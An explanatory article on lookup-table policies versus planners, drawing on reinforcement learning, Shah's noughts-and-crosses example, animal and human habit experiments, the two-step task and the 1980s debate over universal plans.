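# Can stored situation-action rules produce goal-directed behaviour and serve new goals?

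## What is a lookup-table policy, and how does it differ from a planner?

A lookup-table policy is a stored list that pairs each situation with an action. The agent recognises its situation, finds the matching entry and takes the action listed there. A planner instead predicts what each available action would lead to, compares the predictions with a goal, and picks the action that serves the goal best. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and the philosophy of mind all use some version of this distinction. It matters because the two kinds of agent can behave identically for years in familiar situations, then behave differently when the goal changes.

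Most people use both stored rules and planning. A driver on the way to work turns left at the church without thinking, but if the road is closed, the driver has to consider where the other streets go. It is less clear how far enough remembered turns could replace this planning, and whether they could ever take the driver somewhere new.

### The basic terms

A situation, or state, is whatever about the world is relevant to choosing what to do next. For a pedestrian at a crossing, it is the colour of the light and the distance of the nearest car. An action is something the agent can do in that situation, such as walk or wait. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Sutton and Barto, in their textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward), define a policy slightly more broadly, as a mapping from states to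 probabilities of choosing each action. They write it π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, so a policy can also choose at random. The definition doesn't specify how the agent arrives at an action, so "walk on green, wait on red" is the same policy whether the pedestrian has memorised it or works it out again at every crossing.

A lookup-table policy is a stored list of situations and the action to take in each, so the only computation is finding the right line. Someone using a laundry care chart does the same thing when they find a label's symbol on the chart and read off the temperature. *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) describes an extreme version, in which an agent remembers everything it has perceived and uses the entire sequence to find its line. In simple worlds, the current situation is enough to find the line.

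*Goal-Directedness*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, defines a goal as a state of the world that an agent tries to achieve, such as being at the dentist by nine. The entry includes both agents that hold an explicit description of that state and plan towards it, and agents whose policies merely bring it about repeatedly.

A reward is a number that scores what has just happened, while a value is the total reward an agent can expect from some point onwards. If the reward in a bakery is bread, a place near the front of the queue has a high value because it is likely to lead to bread soon, even though the place itself brings no reward. The value of state s under policy π is the expectation of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁, R₂, R₃, … are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

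A world model is information that predicts the next situation from the present situation and an action. A street map, for example, shows that going north from a particular corner leads to the station. A satellite navigation unit is a planner because it searches such a map for a route to a given destination.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with an imaginary maze. A rat turns left or right at the start, then left or right again, and ends in one of four boxes. The two boxes reached by first turning left hold rewards of 0 and 4, and the other two hold 2 and 3. An experienced rat may have stored just two links, "left at the start" and "right at the next junction". Or it may have stored a value for each of the six possible turns, for example 4 for going left at the start and 3 for going right, and choose the turn with the higher value each time. Both methods are model-free because they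 lead the rat to the 4 without any knowledge of where a turn goes. A model-based rat knows the layout of the maze and what each box holds, and compares the paths before it sets off.

Now suppose someone places the rat directly in the best box, where it finds a reward of 1 instead of 4. On its next run, the model-based rat turns right twice and collects 3. The model-free rat still goes left, and must run the maze, possibly many times, before its stored links or values reflect the change. Storing values instead of actions therefore does not by itself solve the problem of a changed goal, because the values summarise past rewards.

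A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input alongside the situation. For example, a traveller can look up their stop and destination on a bus station board and read off the number of the bus. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) gives the usual notation, π(a | s, g), where g is the goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) explains that fixing the goal leaves an ordinary policy. A goal-conditioned policy can be a table, like the bus board, or a planner, like the navigation unit.

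### Shah's noughts-and-crosses players

The best-known illustration of the contrast is in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, which compares two agents playing noughts and crosses. One uses the board and the rules to run minimax, a procedure that follows every line of play to its end, assumes best play on both sides, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other finds the board in a table and plays the move listed beside it, which is the same move the first agent would make.

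Shah then reverses the winning condition, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The minimax player is still optimal, but the table player, Shah writes, "will lose against any opponent with half a brain". It still completes its own rows, which now loses the game, and blocks its opponent's rows, which now helps the opponent avoid losing. Shah uses the example to show that attributing a goal to an agent is a way of predicting what it will do in new circumstances.

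The comparison is not entirely even, because only the minimax player receives the new rules. As Shah describes it, that player takes both the rules and the board as input. The table player's only input is the board, which looks the same under either set of rules. Without the new rules, the minimax player would also have kept building rows of three and lost. Shah's example therefore varies both the information each player receives and what each player can do with it.

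Suppose the table player is also told that three in a row now loses. As it stands, it can't use this information, because its table is indexed by board position and has no entry for a change in the rules. It also can't work out new moves from the old ones. The table gives the centre as the reply to a corner opening, but it doesn't record the defeats that made the other replies bad.

Someone could recompute the table by running minimax once over every board under the new rules, and the player would then be as good as before. But the planning would have happened outside the player and ahead of time. Russell and Norvig note that agents running on stored rules don't consider consequences when they act, because the designer has already worked out the right action for each case. A reply to Shah's essay adds that this table was chosen from all the possible ones according to some goal, which need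 not be anywhere inside the system.

The maker could also have prepared for the rule change by indexing the table by both the board and the rule in force. Nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, allow at most 19,683 boards, so two sets of rules need at most 39,366 lines. Shah called the table "giant", though the same reply concedes that it is not that giant. When the change was announced, the table player would switch as promptly as minimax. But it would have no moves for another new rule, such as one that only diagonals count, unless the maker had included that rule too, whereas minimax can use any rule stated in a form it can read.

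A table player that can learn can also adapt by losing games and correcting its table entries. This is slow because it corrects them one at a time, and the model-free rat recovers slowly for the same reason.

### A building of 25 rooms

Noughts and crosses has an opponent, which complicates the counting. A simpler case is a robot that delivers post in a building of 25 rooms, laid out in a 5 by 5 grid. The robot can move north, south, east or west, and a move into an outer wall leaves it where it is. Sutton and Barto use a grid of this size with these moves to introduce policies and values. The room numbers run row by row from the north-west corner, so room 13 is in the centre and room 25 is in the south-east corner.

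| What the robot stores | Entries | Goal rooms it serves | Work before each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A move for each room, for one goal room | 25 | 1 | Find one line |
| A move for each room and each goal room | 25 × 25 = 625 | 25 | Find one line |
| The room that each move leads to, from each room | 25 × 4 = 100 | 25 | Search |

The first two counts include the idle line for a robot already at its goal. The third includes 20 moves that only bump into a wall.

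The map of moves is also a list, and a robot reads it the same way as a policy table. But a line of the policy table gives an action, whereas a line of the map gives the consequence of a move, which is the same whatever the robot's goal is. The map's 100 entries can therefore serve every goal room, provided the robot can search them for a sequence of moves that reaches the goal. If it can only look up individual lines, the map gives it no directions.

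Suppose the robot is in room 13 and has a letter for room 25. It starts its search with the rooms one move away on the map, which are 8, 12, 14 and 18. None is room 25, so the robot looks up where the moves from those rooms lead. This adds eight new rooms, the next round adds another eight, and the fourth reaches the four corners, including room 25. The robot then traces the route back, for instance through 24, 23 and 18, and makes its first move, south, which the one-goal table would have given in a single lookup.

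For one goal room, then, the table is both quicker and smaller. From the fifth goal room onwards the map has fewer entries than the tables it replaces. Counting memory instead of entries puts the crossing later, since naming one of 25 rooms takes five bits and naming one of four moves takes two, but it still comes, at the eleventh. (Real tasks have far more situations than 25, and the size of the tables then becomes a problem of its own.)

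If the goal changes from room 25 to room 1, every move in the old table is wrong, because the table contains only "south" and "east" and the robot now needs "north" and "west". A planner needs only the new room number. Russell and Norvig make the same point about an automated taxi, whose rules for when to turn and when to go straight work for a single destination and must all be replaced for a new one. If the goal moves only next door, from room 25 to room 24, a table with moves that go south first and then east needs just two new entries: "stop" for room 24 and "west" for room 25. But finding which entries to change requires knowing where the moves lead, and the table doesn't include that information.

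Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVOKE*, a paper on training language models to act as agents, express the separation as a formula. Leaving aside the history of the interaction, which they also include, the worth of action a in state s under goal g is

J_g(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · u_g(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. T is the probability that the action leads to s′, and has no g in it. The goal enters only through u, which scores how useful that consequence is. In the building, T is the map. The score u would be higher the nearer the next room lies to the goal room, and working out that nearness is the job of the search. A line such as "room 13: south" is what remains after someone has combined T with u and thrown both away.

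### Three things that "generalise" can mean

A common complaint about tables is that they do not generalise. The word covers three different failures.

A lookup-table policy can fail in a new situation even when the goal stays the same. If builders add a 26th room and the robot finds itself there with a letter for room 25, its table has no entry for that situation. Russell and Norvig's example is the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle continues to the nest and goes through the motions of plugging it. A planner has a similar problem if its map doesn't include the 26th room. The usual remedy is to treat the new situation as equivalent to a known one, which researchers call state abstraction.

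A new goal can also arrive as an input. The robot reads the room number on the envelope and acts on it. If its table has all 625 lines, it has an entry for every envelope. If its maker filled in only the lines for rooms 1 to 20, the robot can read an envelope for room 21 but has no entry for it. Experiments are then needed to find out whether a policy trained on some goals will do something sensible with the rest.

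The last is a change of goal that the policy has no input for. Reversed noughts and crosses is an example, and so is the box that drops from 4 to 1. In the building, suppose someone has just washed the floor of room 13 and the robot should now go round it. The 625-line table has inputs for the robot's room and the goal room, but none for "avoid 13". A planner that accepts only a room number as its goal cannot take the request either. However, a programmer can make the planner's search skip room 13 without changing any of the map's 100 entries, whereas fixing the table means finding and rewriting every line that leads a robot through that room.

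Whether stored rules can serve new goals depends on how they handle goals supplied as inputs and changes for which the table has no input. The second case is harder because the table was not designed to register such changes. New situations under an old goal are less directly relevant. Abstraction lets one stored rule cover many situations, but it does not necessarily make the rule cover new goals.

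### Why familiar ground cannot tell them apart

A record of an agent's behaviour lists the situations it faced and the action it took in each. If the agent always took the same action in the same situation, that list is a lookup-table policy that reproduces the record perfectly. So if we watch a planner pursue one goal in the same 25 rooms, we can't rule out that it is a lookup table, however long we watch.

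Researchers have a similar difficulty working out which goal a trained network has learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates "distinguishing" levels of a game, where the intended goal and a stand-in for it require different behaviour, from "non-distinguishing" levels, where the same behaviour serves both. In the paper's two cheese-finding games, every training method scored well on the non-distinguishing levels, so only the distinguishing levels showed when a policy had learned the stand-in.

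Guo and colleagues identify the same ambiguity in training. If an agent meets each situation under only one goal, it can fit all its training data by learning a habitual action for each situation. They therefore keep the situation fixed and vary the goal. At the checkout page of a web shop, an agent that wants to buy now should place the order, and one that wants to revise its selection should go back to the cart. A rule based only on the page can't get both right. A table with a column for the goal could, so passing such a test shows that an agent responds to the goal, but not how it does so. Even identifying an agent's goal requires favourable conditions. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behaviour can in principle reveal the goal if the agent maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly, and if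 the observer sees everything and can design new environments to put the agent in.

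## How do psychologists tell a habit from an action aimed at an outcome?

A rat that presses a lever and eats the pellet that drops out may be pressing to get the pellet. Pressing may also be its stored response to that lever in that box, in which case the pellet matters only because it trained the response. Psychologists call the press a goal-directed action if it depends on the rat expecting and wanting the pellet, and a habit if the surroundings are enough to trigger it. Watching more presses doesn't show which it is, just as watching the post robot on its usual round doesn't, so psychologists change something and see whether the behaviour changes.

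The dispute behind these experiments goes back to the 1930s and 1940s. As Goodman (2021) recounts in *Place vs. Response Learning*, Clark Hull held that a rat in a maze learns links between stimuli and responses, such as a right turn at a junction, and that food strengthens these links. Edward Tolman held that the rat learns how the parts of the maze are related and uses this knowledge to reach the food. If a rat always starts in the north arm of a cross-shaped maze and always finds food in the west arm, both theories can explain how it learns to get there. To find out which kind of learning took place, an experimenter starts the rat in the south arm. A rat that has learned to turn right will end up in the east arm, while a rat that has learned where the food is will turn left and go west. Rats do both, depending on factors including how much training they have had and what they can see from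 the maze.

But moving the starting point does not change how attractive the food is. To find out whether a response depends on its goal, an experimenter has to change the goal.

### Making the outcome unwanted

The standard test is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters make an outcome unwanted and check whether the action that produced it stops at once. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes the experiment that established the test, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for either sugar pellets or grain pellets, while the other kind arrived from time to time regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused to eat it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was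 the free food. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it delivered nothing. The rats that now refused the food they had worked for pressed less than the rats that refused the free food.

The experimenters removed the lever during the illness stage, so no rat could press it and get bad food. Rats in both groups fell ill and came to dislike a food, but for the comparison group it was the free food, so illness alone can't explain why one group pressed less. The experimenters also withheld food during the test, because a rat acting from habit could otherwise have pressed, tasted the disgusting pellet and learned to stop. Without pellets, the difference between the groups must come from the rats having learned, on separate occasions, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting.

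If an animal is acting on a stored response, spoiling the food should make no difference. In Edward Thorndike's account of habit, now more than a century old, food strengthens the link between the situation and the response, but the animal keeps no record of what the food was, so spoiling the food can't weaken the link. A stored value has the same limitation, which is why the rat in Sutton and Barto's imaginary maze kept running to the box whose reward had dropped from 4 to 1.

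A rat that knows a lever produces a food may keep pressing after the food has been paired with illness, because it may not yet know that it dislikes the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 rats to perform two actions in a row for sugar water, for example pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half the rats received an illness-inducing injection right after drinking the sugar water, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the drink. The next day, the rats injected right after drinking did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, rats also did less of the first action if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test. Experimenters therefore have to check that the animal now dislikes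 the food. Many now use satiety instead of illness, letting the animal eat its fill of one food just before the test. Satiety wears off, so they can test the same animal with each food in turn.

### How practice turns an action into a habit

Several researchers had tried devaluation before 1981 and found no effect. Perez and Dickinson attribute the difference to the schedule on which the rats earned their food. The earlier experimenters had used interval schedules, in which food becomes available after a varying length of time and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of bringing food. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared the schedules directly, matching the rats so that a press was equally likely to bring food on both. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule. The result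 was the same when they matched how often food arrived.

The amount of training also matters. Adams reported in 1982 that rats given extended training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, even on ratio schedules. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe this persistence after overtraining (training well past the point where the animal has learned the task) as a defining mark of habit.

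In 1985 Dickinson argued that the amount of training has this effect only indirectly. A practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences how pressing more or less often changes the number of pellets it gets. An interval schedule hides this relation from the start, because once a rat presses often enough to collect each pellet as it comes due, extra presses produce no more pellets.

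Perez and Dickinson turned the idea into a formula in which the strength of the response is

I·g + h.

Here g is the goal-directed part, which grows with the correlation the animal has recently experienced between its rates of pressing and reward, and h is the strength of the habit. I is 1 if the animal wants the food and 0 if it doesn't. An S-shaped function then converts the total into a probability of pressing. If g and h are both 0.4, devaluation halves the total from 0.8 to 0.4. If practice has reduced g to almost nothing, devaluation has little effect. On this account a single press can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual, and the test measures how much of it depends on the outcome. This fits the 1983 experiment, in which devaluation reduced the ratio-trained rats' pressing to about the level of the interval-trained rats but did not stop it.

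The effect of practice is not entirely reliable, even in rodents. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) found that only the mice with brief training pressed less on the lever whose food the experimenters had devalued. But Perez and Dickinson also cite a 2010 study in which rats were still sensitive to devaluation after 20 sessions on an interval schedule, where habits should form easily.

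### Breaking the connection between action and outcome

An experimenter can also change what the action achieves without making the food less attractive. In contingency degradation, the animal first learns to press for food. The experimenter then also delivers free food, so that food is just as likely without a press as with one. If a press brings food with probability 0.1, and each second without a press now also brings food with probability 0.1, the advantage of pressing falls from 0.1 to 0. Finally, the experimenter measures pressing while delivering no food, because arriving food could prompt the animal to press or keep it busy eating.

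Adding free food can separate the two kinds of behaviour. Presses still bring food as often as before, so they continue to reinforce the stored link between lever and press, but an animal that compares what happens with and without a press should press less. Stopping the food wouldn't separate them, because unrewarded presses weaken a habit too.

In the formula from Guo and colleagues, devaluation changes u, the value of a consequence, while contingency degradation changes T, the chance that an action leads to it. Smith and Graybiel report that psychologists came to expect a habit to be insensitive to both. Contingency degradation is the less decisive test because the animal keeps collecting food under the new arrangement. A model-free learner that stores one value for pressing and another for waiting will eventually learn that waiting is just as rewarding, so only how quickly its behaviour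 changes distinguishes it from a planner.

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) used devaluation and a harsher version of the contingency test on 27 mice whose heads were held still. This set-up will let researchers follow individual neurons through a microscope as a habit forms. The mice pressed a lever for sips of a chocolate or vanilla drink. For some days every press was rewarded. The mice then spent one day on a 15-second interval schedule, followed by either two or seven daily one-hour sessions on a 30-second interval schedule.

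In the devaluation test, each mouse drank as much as it wanted for 45 minutes and then could press the lever for ten minutes without reward. It drank the flavour it had worked for on one test day and the other flavour on another day. Mice trained for two days pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had earned, while those trained for seven days pressed about equally on both days.

Manusky and colleagues then delivered the drink automatically every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the timer, so a mouse got the most drinks by not pressing the lever. The mice with less training pressed less. The overtrained mice pressed more and received fewer drinks, and they still pressed more in an unrewarded test the next day.

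In an experiment with 39 mice, the researchers also silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier work had linked to habits. Overtrained mice with this region silenced behaved like lightly trained ones in both tests. Because the silencing took effect only during testing, the mice must already have known what the lever produced, even though that knowledge wasn't controlling what they did. An animal can therefore fail a devaluation test and still have a usable model of the consequences.

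### Habits are hard to produce in people

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect of practice in 31 people, who pressed keys for two kinds of snack and then ate one kind until they were tired of it. Those trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those trained for one. Other researchers have struggled to repeat this. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits by repetition, two of them with Tricomi's task.

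In one of these experiments, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal when a rectangle appeared on a screen, to avoid an electric shock to the wrist on the same side. One group had six training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they would get no more shocks there. A student acting from habit should still have pressed the pedal for that side, but the students with more training were no more likely to do so. Ninety-nine trials is not much practice compared with years of driving to work. Too little practice is a less convincing explanation for the results of the attempts with Tricomi's task, because they followed a procedure that had apparently produced habits before.

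Two more teams repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found no effect of training. But most of their participants hardly changed their behaviour after devaluation, even after only one day of practice. The teams concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that further training makes no difference.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation, that many of these participants still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it during the test, so they could have been saving it for later. They could also have been trying to do well in the experiment, or pressing a key because they were bored. In each case they would be acting for an outcome, but the test would count their behaviour as a habit.

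To make the devaluation stronger, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. They trained participants for one or three days, then told them that one of the two items would now cost them money. This time, most of the 107 people they analysed adjusted. A statistical analysis put 71 of them in a group that clearly responded to the change, and even the other 36 mostly pressed somewhat less for the devalued item. Longer training again did not make people less responsive. The responsive group included 40 of the 52 people with three days of training but only 31 of the 55 with one day, the reverse of what habit formation predicts.

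The participants who rated the devalued item as less unpleasant also tended to change their behaviour less. The correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how far behaviour shifted was 0.32. The researchers found weaker correlations, 0.20 and 0.28, when they reanalysed the data from the two snack experiments. These correlations are too small to show that every apparent habit was a failed devaluation. The money version also differed in that an announcement just before the test encouraged participants to think about consequences. But the results undermine the claim that one day of key-pressing had made most people act out of habit.

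People may also form habits and then suppress them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which participants made habitual responses when they had to answer very quickly, and goal-directed ones when they had longer to prepare. A test without time pressure would miss such habits.

### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment usually makes one change and gives one result per person. To follow decisions from trial to trial, researchers often use the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In a simplified version, the player chooses A or B, and the choice opens one of two boxes, which may contain a coin. Choosing A opens box a on 70 per cent of trials and box b on the other 30 per cent. Choosing B does the reverse. The chance of finding a coin in each box changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

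The informative trials are those where a rare transition leads to a coin. Suppose the player chooses A, and box b opens and contains a coin. A model-free player becomes more likely to choose A again, because choosing A was followed by a win. A model-based player becomes more likely to switch to B, because it has learned that box b is good and B usually opens it.

To see this in numbers, suppose that A, B and both boxes start with a value of 0.5, and that the coin raises whichever value the player updates to 0.6. The model-free player now values A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The model-based player instead raises the value of box b, then computes

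A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

and prefers B. Over many trials, then, a model-free player tends to repeat rewarded choices whichever box opened. In a model-based player, a reward encourages repetition after a common transition and discourages it after a rare one. Researchers use this pattern as the signature of planning. People usually show a mixture of the two.

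### How a table can pass for a planner

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulated players to show that the signature can appear without any planning. In the original task, their simulated planner found a reward on 55.7 per cent of trials and their simple model-free player on 55.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random choice, so an animal has little reason to plan. They therefore simulated a version with stronger contrasts. The common transition happens 80 per cent of the time, and one box gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, with the two probabilities swapping from time to time. In this version, the planner found a reward on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free player on 59.4 per cent.

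But the stronger contrasts also made the task easier to pass without planning. Akam and colleagues simulated a player that remembers which box it opened last time and whether there was a coin in it. It treats each of the four combinations as a separate situation and learns, model-free, which choice most often yields a coin there. It ends up with four rules: after a coin in a, choose A; after a coin in b, choose B; after nothing in a, choose B; after nothing in b, choose A. The table below shows which choice each kind of player favours after having chosen A.

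| What happened after choosing A | Simple model-free player | Planner | Four-line table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box a (common), coin | A | A | A |
| Box b (rare), coin | A | B | B |
| Box a (common), no coin | B | B | B |
| Box b (rare), no coin | B | A | A |

The last two columns are identical. This works because a coin in box a is evidence that a is currently the good box, and A is the usual way to open it. With payoffs of 0.8 and 0.2, and no earlier reason to favour either box, a single coin in a makes it 80 per cent likely that a is the good one. This remains true each time the boxes swap roles, so the player's behaviour follows the changing rewards while its four-line table stays the same. Similarly, a noughts-and-crosses table indexed by the rule in force would switch as soon as the rule changed.

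Akam and colleagues could still distinguish this player from a planner by looking at earlier trials. A planner's choices reflect rewards from many past trials, with gradually fading influence, while the four-line player responds only to the last one. They then simulated a player that uses all its past results to estimate which box is currently better and has a fixed choice for each answer. This player never works out where A or B leads, yet it won about as often as the planner and looked very similar to it in the analysis of earlier trials. The researchers could distinguish the two only by fitting each candidate strategy to the full sequence of choices, a method that can rank only the strategies a researcher has thought to include.

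Even the simple model-free player showed some of the planning signature in the version with stronger contrasts, for a separate reason. A player that already has a strong preference is more likely to be choosing correctly, and correct choices lead more often to a coin after a common transition. The player then repeats the choice because of its earlier preference, but in the analysis the repetition looks like an effect of the combination of coin and transition. Including whether the choice was correct in the analysis removed this artefact, but the player with the four-line table still showed the signature.

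None of this shows that people use such tables. Akam and colleagues accept the strong evidence that people plan when they have been told how the task works. They worry more about heavily trained animals, which have thousands of trials to learn that the location of the last reward is a useful cue. The simulations also show that a behaviour counts as model-free only relative to what the agent treats as its situation, which may differ from the experimenter's description.

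### Do the two tests agree?

Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) gave the same people both tests in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. In their first experiment, 90 people played two two-step games online, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, the researchers started hiding the results of each choice. Four trials later, they announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, so any more coins of that kind would be worthless. They then counted how often people kept paying to play each game. Many stopped playing for the worthless coins, while many others played for both kinds equally often.

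People who had shown more of the model-based signature during the game were more likely to stop playing for worthless coins, but the strength of the model-free signature did not predict who would stop. A player could have passed this test without using anything learned in the game, because the colour of the screen's border showed which coin was on offer. Gillan and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 95 people, in which one box held gold coins and the other silver. Towards the end of training, they made one box pay 90 per cent of the time so that people would come to prefer it, then made its coins worthless. To respond correctly, a player had to know which choice usually opened which box. Again, only the model-based signature predicted who would switch.

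This also bears on the problem that Akam and colleagues raised. A person using the four-line table would score as model-based in the game, but the table has no line for a full container, and with the results hidden, the person sees no new coins that could trigger its rules. If most high scores had come from such tables, those scores shouldn't have predicted who would abandon the worthless coins. The relationship survived when Gillan and colleagues took account of how well participants had understood the instructions, which counts against the explanation that attentive people do better at both tasks.

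Failing the devaluation test was not linked to model-free learning, which suggests that people failed because they had learned little about consequences, rather than because they had formed especially strong habits. The paper's title implies that learning a model prevents habits, but the data are correlations between individuals and don't establish this.

### Responding to a change in value without searching

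Passing a devaluation test takes very little planning. Suppose a rat has stored that the left lever brings sugar and the right lever brings grain, and has separately stored how much it likes each food. Before pressing, it looks up which food each lever brings and how much it likes that food. If eating grain then makes it ill, its stored liking for grain falls, and it stops pressing the right lever at once, even if the test provides no food. The rat is a planner of the simplest kind, because it predicts a consequence and compares it with what it wants. It does this with two lookups, without searching through sequences of actions as the post robot did with its map. Stored predictions can also cover longer stretches of the future, as successor features do.

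An agent could pass the devaluation test using only a lookup table, if the table had separate entries for when the agent wants the food and when it doesn't. Adams and Dickinson's rats could not have learned such entries, because they had never pressed the lever while disgusted by its food. An animal that had often pressed for a food both when hungry for it and when tired of it might have learned them. A prompt change in behaviour therefore shows that the agent's choice depends on the outcome's current value, but how much it reveals about the mechanism depends on whether the agent has experienced the same change in value before.

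## How large must a table be to replace planning?

A table can replace a planner if it lists the right action for every combination of situation and goal that will come up. The post robot's table needs 625 lines, which any computer can store. In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about whether robots in less tidy surroundings could also rely on stored actions, even with only one goal.

### Schoppers's universal plans

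A classical planning program takes a starting situation and a goal, and produces a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. The sequence is useful only while the world behaves as the program predicted. Schoppers (2008), in *Moving Walls*, recalls a robot called Flakey whose program assumed a doorway where there was none and treated a wall as an obstacle the robot could move. The program worked well only where it used sensor feedback, and elsewhere its built-in assumptions overrode the sensors.

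*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed a planning program that receives a goal but no starting situation. Because events can't be predicted, the program specifies a reaction for each anticipated situation. This produces a universal plan, a complete map from situations to actions for one goal. The robot checks its sensors, takes the action for the current situation, and checks again. In one of Schoppers's examples, a baby wanders about and knocks over the blocks that a robot is stacking. The robot then takes the action its plan gives for the new situation and continues from there.

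All the planning happens in advance, as it did for Shah's table player, and a new goal requires a new universal plan. Researchers then debated whether even one such plan would fit in a robot's memory.

### Ginsberg's count

The best-known attack is Ginsberg's 1989 paper *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea*. Ginsberg ignored the work of preparing the plan and asked only how much hardware it would take to store one.

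Suppose a robot has n sensors, each either on or off. Ginsberg assumed that every combination of readings can occur and that the readings determine the right action, so there are 2ⁿ situations. To keep the count simple, suppose the robot only chooses whether to act or wait. With two sensors there are four situations and two choices in each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible plans. With three sensors there are eight situations and 2⁸ = 256 plans, and with n sensors there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ plans.

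The robot doesn't have to store its plan as a literal list. Ginsberg allowed any electronic circuit built from gates, components that each combine two on-off signals into one. There are 16 kinds of gate, because a gate can respond in two ways to each of the four combinations of inputs. To describe a circuit of g gates, one has to say which kind each gate is and where its two inputs come from, which can be any of the g gates or n sensors. One also has to say which signal controls the action. There are therefore at most

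16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

circuits of this size. Each circuit carries out only one plan, so there have to be at least as many circuits as plans.

Take n = 30. The robot can be in 2³⁰ situations, or about 1.07 billion, and the number of plans is 2 raised to that power. Taking logarithms to base 2, the number of gates must satisfy

4g + (2g + 1) log₂(g + 30) ≥ 1,073,741,824.

At 20 million gates the left side is about 1.05 billion, slightly too small, and it reaches the target at about 20.4 million gates. A typical plan needs about this many gates, and few plans need far fewer. Circuits of 10 million gates can carry out fewer than one plan in 2^500,000,000. Modern chips have room for 20 million gates, but each extra sensor nearly doubles the requirement, which reaches about 15 billion gates for 40 sensors and about 12 trillion for 50.

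Ginsberg also argued that everyday tasks would be hard to store. One was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can stand in more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, each of which needs a stored action. Nils Nilsson had produced a universal plan for this task, but only by adding purpose-built sensors, such as one that detected how much of the word was already in place. In chess, moving one piece one square can change which move is best, so there is little reason to expect neighbouring positions to share a table entry.

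The baby is also harder to deal with than Schoppers suggested. If it keeps moving the first block while you fetch the second, you might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. The sensible choice depends on where the blocks are, where the baby is, and whose baby it is.

Ginsberg did not object to storing responses to likely events, and he thought an incomplete plan was reasonable for walking or playing a video game, where speed matters more than reflection. Nilsson had suggested that the table could include the action "plan", so that the robot would start a planner whenever the table had no better entry. Ginsberg agreed that this would work, but pointed out that the table would then only store plans the robot already had.

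### Real tasks are not arbitrary

The count describes the average over all conceivable plans, almost all of which are patternless lists of "act" and "wait" that nobody would want. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same argument would make vision impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Eyes and cameras are useful because images have structure, and Chapman expected the link between perception and action to have structure too.

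Ginsberg had noticed that the count is a problem for planners too, since a computer running a planner is also made of gates. Ginsberg answered that people manage to work out what to do, so a machine might learn to do the same, provided the world behaves predictably. Chapman took this as a concession, because a world regular enough for planning may also be regular enough for compact stored rules.

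To show this, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies whatever stack of blocks is furthest to the right. With 45 blocks there are 45! arrangements, or about 10⁵⁶. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them, using a circuit of 152 gates to make its decisions.

Blockhead keeps track of a few places in the scene with movable markers. It puts one on any block and moves it down to the table, back up one block, and then right in jumps until there is nothing further. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy. Blockhead finds another block with the same letter and moves anything on top of it to the table. It then puts that block in place and moves the first marker up to the next letter. It never needs to know which blocks were in the way, so the enormous number of ways they could be arranged doesn't matter.

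The count of 152 gates excludes the visual system, which can find a block with a given letter anywhere in the scene. In Chapman's program, this system read the blocks' positions directly from the computer's memory instead of working them out from an image. The visual system therefore does some of the work that the stored rules would otherwise have to do. Ginsberg had already warned that a sufficiently sophisticated sensor could do all the planning and output "take action 1 now". Blockhead also stores the positions of its markers, so it can act differently in two scenes that look identical. These positions are part of its situation, as the term is used here.

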